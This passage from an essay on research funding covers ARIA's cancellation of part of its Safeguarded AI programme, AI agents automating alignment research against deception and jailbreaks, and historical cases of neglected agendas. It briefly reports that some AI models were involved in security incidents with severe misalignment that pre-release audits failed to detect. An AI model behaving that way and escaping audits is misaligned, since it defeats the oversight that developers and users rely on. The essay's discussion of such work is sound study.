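The cancellation wasted much of the applicants' work. If ARIA funded all five planning teams, with one or two people each, they spent between 17 and 35 person-months on their proposals. Other applicants had to prepare theirs without that money, and all applicants needed promises from outside funders that would now go unused. ARIA had warned them that they could lose if their proposals were too weak, but not that it might stop wanting the work. Cancelling before the interviews at least saved them that step. The interview with Dalrymple gives only ARIA's side, and strong teams may stop applying to a funder that often withdraws this late.

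### The other changes to the programme

ARIA kept the £18m in the programme and moved it into the tools, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. The tools originally served mainly to check the control of physical systems. ARIA now wants them to cover software, computer hardware and scientific models too, and to let many AI agents work on proofs in parallel while people examine the assumptions.

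ARIA then dropped a second part of the plan. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, says that ARIA will not hold the next funding round for applications in energy, transport and similar industries. The nine existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The tooling contracts did not change. The new priority for applications is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

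The two cancellations were made for different reasons. ARIA had hoped its industrial projects would demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It now says rapid progress has falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The failure of that assumption would have counted against the projects even if nobody else was going to do the work. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. A funder who still expects such an agreement could accept Dalrymple's reason for cancelling TA2 but want to continue the industrial applications.

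Dalrymple became an adviser in spring 2026, after almost three years as director, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that fixed terms force directors to cut projects that aren't working. Dalrymple had designed TA2 and cancelled it himself months before he stepped down, although a new director might well find it easier to abandon a predecessor's plans.

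### When is "it will arrive anyway" a good reason?

A funder who expects a result to arrive by default should check whether it will arrive in the form the agenda needs. ARIA gave applicants up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. AI companies may produce the technical capabilities through their ordinary business, but that won't create an independent British non-profit that keeps those capabilities secure. Dalrymple's forecast doesn't cover this part of the plan, but the doubts about gatekeepers probably apply to it, because a secure home for such a system matters less if few countries will require one.

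Other projects may also have been relying on the cancelled one. Under the original timetable, the teams building the tools would have handed their code to the TA2 organisation for maintenance in August or September 2027. ARIA saved the cost of the machine-learning research, but the tools still need maintenance, and in May 2026 Ammann listed who will maintain them after the programme as an open question.

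The best part of ARIA's decision was putting the money into tools for checking proofs. A team adapting frontier models to write proofs would have competed with companies that improve those models every few months. A good proof checker becomes more useful as the models improve, because they can give it more proofs to check. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models with the tools, since a checker that requires a proof covering every case is harder to fool than a set of tests. If they do, ARIA will have made the default it is counting on more likely.

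A grant can be worth making even if companies will probably release an equivalent tool. Suppose a tool would be worth £12m for each year of use over the next ten years, and an £18m grant would finish it in two. The funder could turn the same £18m into £36m of benefit elsewhere. If nobody else would build the tool, the grant is worth £96m. If companies are certain to release an equivalent in three years, the grant gains only one year of use, worth £12m. With an 80 percent chance of that release and a 20 percent chance that no equivalent ever appears, the grant is worth about £29m, so the funder should cut it. Two-thirds of that £29m comes from the 20 percent chance that no equivalent appears. If the chance of a release were below about 71 percent, the grant would be worth more than £36m and the funder should keep it.

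The threshold also depends on the team's chance of finishing, and falls from 71 to 29 percent if that chance is only 50 percent. Dalrymple gave no probability and no date more exact than "soon", so outsiders can't easily check his forecast. He relied on METR's measurements of software work, which is related to building mathematical models of a power grid but isn't the same skill. A funder can usually limit the damage from a wrong forecast by returning to the agenda, but Safeguarded AI ends in December 2027, so ARIA would have little time to do so within the programme.

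### What AI could do a year later

AI's ability to write software has supported the forecast so far. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which the testers estimated would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Her reading list also includes a *Nature* paper from November 2025 on formal mathematical proof at olympiad level. AI has also become good at finding software faults. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

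Proving that large, working software has no such flaws is a harder test of the forecast. An earlier American military programme showed that this is possible on a small scale. Attackers failed to break formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, even on a real helicopter. But the effort of writing such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software. ARIA expects AI to change this, and describes its eight cybersecurity projects as a test of whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. So a year after Dalrymple's forecast, ARIA was still funding work to test a central part of it.

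Even with better proof search, someone will also still have to specify what to prove. The organisers of a mathematics competition supply the statement, but for a bank's payment system, someone has to decide what "secure" means, write it down exactly and notice what the definition leaves out. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more on these specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. This is a good reason for ARIA to keep funding tools for writing and checking them.

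The new cybersecurity work could also be overtaken, since software companies have their own reasons to fix their products. ARIA has at least planned for this. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay on its plans, describes projects that run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their ambitions. After each sprint, ARIA can reassess what an ordinary model would achieve without ARIA's funding.

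### Should slow agendas wait for automated researchers?

The same reasoning could apply to much of AI safety. If AI systems will soon do research quickly and cheaply, a funder might hold off on funding a slow agenda until those systems can take it over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked in April whether models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up model development. A study published that August gives a partial answer.

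Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and answering harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, write a description of a new training method, train the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and send it to a separate program for scoring.

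A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model gave honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterwards, the method scored 75 percent. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's result on every one. They kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

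For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, excluding processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

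The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours and could not use scores to improve their ideas, whereas the agents did so repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. There is also reason to doubt the claim that the fixes left the models' general abilities intact. The check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points, and the models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 points or more on five of them.

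The agents also depended on earlier human work. On the problem of excessive agreement, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach that other researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues took away the agents' literature survey, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap on that problem, down from 29 percent, though this was a single run. If funders stopped paying people to develop new approaches, later agents might have less to build on.

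The study's choice of problems matters most to a funder thinking of waiting, because all ten had benchmarks before the study began. Chen and colleagues avoided problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say, where people can't reliably tell whether an answer is right and an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. Many agendas are slow because their answers are hard to check in this way. An agent can try 150 ways to raise a score, but MIRI's researchers had no score for how well they understood the nature of agency. Benchmarks also miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. After several of its models were involved in security incidents, Anthropic said its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment.

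Even so, waiting can be sensible, depending on which parts of an agenda AI will be able to speed up. Suppose an agenda would take people ten years, and in three years AI will make the research five times as fast. If AI can speed up every part of it, a group that starts now finishes after 4.4 years and a group that waits finishes after five. Starting now then means paying three years of salaries to get the result only about seven months sooner. But suppose the first three years of the work go into defining the problem and building a test for success, and AI can't speed up that part. The group that starts now still finishes after 4.4 years, while the group that waits finishes after 7.4.

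A funder with a limited budget could therefore pay for that early work now and leave the search for methods until later. This would fit the division of labour Chen and colleagues suggest, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. Coefficient Giving went further with Resolution and funded a large programme immediately. A group that already knows its problem well can use better AI as soon as it appears, whereas a funder who has waited must first find the people.

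## What is lost when a slow agenda is cut, or a failing one is kept?

A funder that ends an agenda shortly before better tools arrive may lose a trained group as well as time, because people who have moved to other jobs are hard to bring back. Defenders of patience usually cite neural networks, which are the basis of today's language models even though most funders showed little interest in them for long periods.

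### Neural networks before they worked

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron with money from the US Navy. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, a rule adjusts the weights. The rule always finds weights that classify every example correctly, if any exist.

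In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that for some simple problems, no choice of weights gives the right answers. Suppose a perceptron should answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on. It adds up the weights of the switches that are on and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. Each switch alone must produce a yes, so both weights must be larger than the threshold. With both switches off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold can't be negative. The two weights together are then also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both switches are on. An extra layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but nobody then had a practical way to train one. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that work on more layers would be "sterile", although they thought it important for someone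 to check.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that the retreat had begun before the book, which popular histories blame for ending the funding. Several groups had already left the subject because they couldn't train networks with more layers. ARPA, the defence agency that paid for much of American AI research, was backing symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules.

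In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. He wrote that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers promised, and he criticised general-purpose robots most. The council then withdrew most of its support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few British universities. At about the same time, the American defence agency ended a speech recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth around $3 million a year. These cuts fell mainly on symbolic AI and robotics. Neural networks had little funding left to cut by then, though reliable totals are hard to find. Lighthill was also less critical of computer models of the brain than of robots, so his report is a weaker example of funders ending neural network research than many retellings suggest.

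Some researchers continued with other funding. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, working at the laboratories of Japan's public broadcaster, described a forerunner of today's image-recognition networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. People had left the field because it lacked such a training method. Interest returned, then faded again in the 1990s because other methods gave similar results with less trouble, even though Yann LeCun's networks were by then reading bank cheques.

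In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme on neural computation under Hinton, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. It cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Universities already paid the members' salaries, and the programme gave them meetings, students to talk to and a reason to stay with the subject. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their network had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

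Neglect accounts for at most part of the delay between 1969 and 2012. The winning network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics processors, and no amount of research funding could have bought either in 1975. This was an outside obstacle of the kind Branahl describes. Steadier support might have brought backpropagation into use a decade sooner, since several people had worked out versions of it by the mid-1970s, but researchers would still have had to wait for the hardware. The Canadian money did so much because the sum was small enough to spend before anyone knew when the wait would end, and because a few skilled people were ready when it did.

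Katalin Karikó's work on messenger RNA, which carries instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery, had a similar history. She joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, repeatedly failed to win grants, and accepted a demotion in 1995. Colleagues in cardiology and then neurosurgery found positions for her. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman, who had his own research money, showed that altering one of the molecule's building blocks prevented a damaging immune reaction. The main mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 depend on this kind of alteration, and Karikó and Weissman shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

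### The failures missing from these stories

Both histories start with a success and work backwards, so they can't show whether one neglected idea in ten eventually succeeds or one in ten thousand. Suppose funders cut 200 agendas, and four of them turn out twenty years later to have been important. Funding all 200 for those twenty years at £1m a year each would have cost £4bn, or £1bn for each important one.

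A fair comparison group would include every agenda that reviewers cut or refused at a given date, selected without regard to what happened next. Someone would follow them all for the same number of years, including those whose researchers found other work. To learn what the funding changed, they would also follow agendas that reviewers narrowly decided to keep. A large foundation could build this group from its own files, but outsiders couldn't.

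The closest thing to a full count concerns papers rather than agendas. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined the citations of 22 million papers over more than a century. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measured how far below the line it stayed in between:

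*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper has a high *B* if it gets few citations for a long time and then reaches a high peak. A 1906 paper on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces, has the highest score, and its citations took off in 2002. Citations of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics took off in 1994. Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores separating such papers from ordinary ones, and concluded that late recognition is "not exceptional".

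The same data can also support cutting an agenda. A paper that nobody cites until it gets six citations in its twelfth year has a *B* of 33, almost enough to put it in the top 1 percent, so even such a modest revival is uncommon. Ke and colleagues also left out papers with no citations, about 36 percent of the database. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's coauthors, told Nature in 2015 that he would expect a ten-year-old paper without citations to stay uncited forever. *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan, Winnink and Bornmann, 2019) found that, for medical papers cited in patents, the chance of waking from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer.

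Citations are at best a rough guide to agendas. A forgotten paper costs nothing to keep, and many of the papers that were first widely cited years after publication had eminent authors whose funding had not been cut. Still, Ke and colleagues' data give a good reason not to judge theoretical work by its citations in the first few years.

### What patient funding buys

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) came closer to testing the effect of patient funding. It studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds people rather than projects. In the 1990s the institute appointed them for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and gave those it dropped two more years of declining support. Ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health usually ran for three to five years, covered a specified project,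 and ended if the renewal application failed.

The researchers compared 73 of the institute's investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but mostly relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first's. By their estimates, the institute's support increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

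This is the best evidence for patience in this debate, but the institute didn't choose its investigators at random and may have seen promise that their earlier papers didn't show. It also gave them more money, prestige and expert advice, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. In Myers and Tham's survey, a longer grant alone hardly changed professors' plans, which suggests that the other benefits mattered.

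The institute also protected scientists and let them change direction. A funder who copied it would promise a group five years of salaries, and the group might abandon its original agenda in the second year. For much the same reason, MIRI could end its 2017 agenda without losing its grant. The study therefore supports patience with able people more than with a particular idea.

### Giving up together

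A community can drop a good idea even if each member reasons sensibly. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who choose between a familiar method and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who currently favour the new method test it and share the results with their contacts. If everyone hears about an early run of bad luck, everyone may go back to the familiar method. Nobody then tests the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. When fewer scientists hear about the bad results, some keep testing and can correct the mistake. The less connected groups reached the right answer more often but took longer.

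Stomach ulcers are the standard example. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients. Most doctors attributed ulcers to acid for the next thirty years, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most of them. But a later analysis of medical writing from the decade before Palmer's report suggests that doctors had already lost interest in bacteria. As with *Perceptrons*, people have probably blamed a famous negative result for a decline that began before it.

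The simulation results are also sensitive to the models' assumptions. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that stubborn scientists can also keep a second option under study, but that a community with both stubborn members and poor communication never agrees. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the model's settings and found that limited communication helps only when the better option is hard to identify, for example because it is only slightly better or the tests are small. They call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that ways of preserving variety can do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work.

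AI safety has small groups and noisy tests, so early agreement may be dangerous there, though no funder can be sure. A funder can get most of the benefit of delaying agreement without hiding results. The communities in Zollman's model fail when testing stops, so a funder can pay one group to keep testing an unpopular method while everybody reads everybody else's data.

### Staying too long

Historians don't write about discoveries that were missed because the right people were busy with something else, so the evidence for this kind of loss comes mostly from experiments and from business.

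In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the role of a company executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Everyone then saw figures showing that the chosen division had either improved or declined, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the choice and seen it go badly gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

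There can be good reasons to put money into a struggling division. But students who had inherited the original decision gave several million dollars less than those who had made it, even though both groups saw the same bad figures, so the difference must come from having made the choice. Staw thought people invest more to prove that they were right. The students were handling imaginary money, and a grantmaker with colleagues to answer to might behave better or worse.

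Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput later studied real losses at 132 Californian banks over nine years. They reported in 1997 that after senior managers left, banks were quicker to admit that loans had gone bad. The departures may not have been the cause, since a bank might replace its managers because it has already decided to face its losses. But the finding is consistent with the experiment and with ARIA's argument for limiting its directors' terms. A foundation can get some of the same effect by asking a grantmaker who didn't recommend the original grant to review the renewal.

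AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, tried to change how it ended projects across the whole company. It had rewarded research units partly for how many possible drugs they put forward, and teams could continue a project without good evidence that the drug did what they hoped. From 2011 the company asked each team for evidence on five points: whether the biological target affects the disease, whether the drug reaches the right tissue, whether it is safe enough, which patients it should help, and whether it would be worth selling. Managers encouraged what they called truth-seeking, which included not putting off the experiments most likely to end a project.

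In 2018 the company's scientists reported that 19 percent of its candidate drugs from 2012 to 2016 had made it through the last stage of clinical trials, compared with 4 percent of those from 2005 to 2010. The industry's rate was about 6 percent.

The improvement is large, but it's hard to say what caused it. The company was assessing its own reform and had no comparison group. It started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. It also closed laboratories, concentrated on fewer diseases and changed many of its leaders during the same years. A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more drugs, either. A company gets about four drugs whether it takes 100 candidates forward with a 4 percent success rate or 21 with a 19 percent rate, although it spends far less in the second case.

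In AstraZeneca's figures, a project that ends in its first year counts as a failure, just like one that ends in its sixth. Ending projects sooner saves money, but it can raise the success rate only if it happens before a drug counts as a candidate, or if the freed staff improve the remaining projects. Much of the rise in the success rate probably came from choosing better candidates, so the figures are better evidence for demanding proof at the start than for cutting projects faster later on.

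### What a safety funder stands to lose

Experimental skill is the part of an agenda most likely to disappear with its team. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described how British laboratories had tried to copy a new kind of laser. None of those he studied succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with someone who had a working laser. Training a large autoencoder or running a convincing test of deception may also involve unwritten knowledge. Public code and models reduce the loss, as with Google DeepMind's autoencoders, but most of what MIRI's researchers learned from their unpublished agenda probably left with them.

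Some people conclude that funders should support doubtful agendas for now, since stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. Others in the field reply that stopping is often harder, because an agenda can be very hard to close once people earn their living from it, particularly when outsiders can't judge the work.

A company can end a research agenda more easily than a nonprofit that has only one. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within days of its leaders' departure, and DeepMind's managers gave their interpretability researchers other problems. Companies can do this because the staff still have jobs. A nonprofit with a single agenda is much more likely to keep a failing one, because ending it may mean closing the organisation, and the people who know the most about the work have the most to lose. Before making a first grant to such a group, the funder should consider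 how hard it will be to withdraw.

### Protecting good agendas from bad decisions

A funder can reduce the damage from wrong cuts without keeping everything, but few of the usual safeguards have had a proper test.

Having several funders who judge for themselves is probably the most valuable safeguard against cutting a sound agenda, but it also makes an unsound one more likely to survive. If each of four funders has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound agenda and they decide independently, the chance that all four reject it is under 0.2 percent. If three of them copy the first, it is 20 percent. If each also has a 20 percent chance of wrongly accepting an unsound agenda, the chance that at least one accepts it is 59 percent when they decide independently and 20 percent when three copy the first. Independence is therefore more worthwhile when one funder can keep an agenda going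 cheaply.

History offers some support for this. Mabrok describes how the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift in 1894. Cambridge mathematicians dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider, but researchers in Göttingen used similar ideas to design wings, and the British eventually accepted them. Similarly, Fukushima's position at a Japanese broadcaster gave neural network research a place to continue. Both examples are subject to survivorship bias. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is so much larger than other funders that a smaller one may be tempted to treat its refusal to fund a project as proof that the project isn't worth funding. Something similar could happen if grantmakers and researchers all consult the same few AI models, since work that those models undervalue or do badly may lose support everywhere at once.

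A large funder can imitate several small ones by reserving a share of its budget for unpopular work, which averaging scores tends to eliminate. On the Long-Term Future Fund's scale, a proposal with scores of 5, 5, −3 and −3 averages 1 and falls below the threshold of 2.9, while one that four people mildly like at 3 gets the money. The funder could let any one grantmaker spend part of the reserved share without the others' approval. Zollman's simulations and the Howard Hughes study indirectly support this, but neither tested a reserved share or showed how big it should be. The danger is that an idea may be unpopular because it is bad. Letting a different person choose each year would at least stop the share from funding one grantmaker's favourites indefinitely.

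Small maintenance grants have an appealing precedent in the Canadian programme and some support from theory. In *Theoretical research without projects*, Navascués and Budroni (2018) model a funder who divides its budget among groups whose output rises with funding, but by less and less. Schemes that favour previously funded groups, even when results are equal, can produce a tiny fraction of the possible output. For example, if output grows as the square root of funding, a hundred groups with £1m each produce ten times as much as one group with £100m.

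Navascués and Budroni's simplest alternative is to give each group a share of the next budget equal to its share of the latest results. This would end a slow agenda, because a group that produces nothing in one period gets no money in the next and so can never produce anything again. Their model also allows for a guaranteed minimum budget, which would prevent this. A funder who rewards recent results therefore needs to guarantee a minimum for any group it expects to be slow.

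Floor funding has to be low, and the funder has to be selective about who gets it. Even if maintaining each of the 200 imaginary agendas cost £100,000 a year instead of £1m, saving each of the four important ones would still cost £100m. Floor funding makes most sense for a group that is waiting for something specific, has knowledge that would be hard to rebuild, and already has part of its salaries paid by someone else. It makes little sense for a group that could run the decisive experiment now.

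Exit grants protect people and also make it easier to stop. Howard Hughes investigators had two years of reduced support after a failed review, though nobody has measured the effect of that support. There is some experimental evidence for the general idea. In a 1992 study of ways to reduce overcommitment, Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less into a losing choice when failure was less threatening to them, and that setting a minimum target beforehand also helped. A grantmaker who knows that a team will have a year to find new work may be more willing to say that the agenda is over, and the team may be more willing to agree. Part of the money should pay for writing up what the group knows and keeping its code usable.

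Without that requirement, the record of a failed agenda is likely to be thin. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments and reported in 2014 that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. Most of the null results had never been written up. A funder can hold back the last payment until a report appears, unless the findings would be dangerous to release. Ke and colleagues' sleeping papers show that a written result can go unused for decades without losing its value, but Collins's lasers suggest that the write-up will leave out some of the method. A recorded demonstration or a few months' overlap with another team might preserve more of it.

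Writing down conditions for reviving an agenda has the least evidence behind it, but it takes almost no effort. In 1970, a funder leaving neural networks could have written that it would look again when somebody found a practical way to train networks with several layers. It would then have returned by 1986, which was too early for the results of 2012, so a second condition about computing power would have been useful. The DeepMind team could make its conditions for returning to sparse autoencoders just as specific.

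Somebody also has to notice when a condition is met. The former team will often be the first to know, but it has an interest in saying so, and the relevant advance may come from another field. In Ke and colleagues' study of "sleeping beauties", papers that went largely uncited for years before attracting attention, about 80 percent of the top thousand got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A funder could therefore pay someone in a neighbouring field for a day or two each year to read the old conditions and report whether anything has changed.
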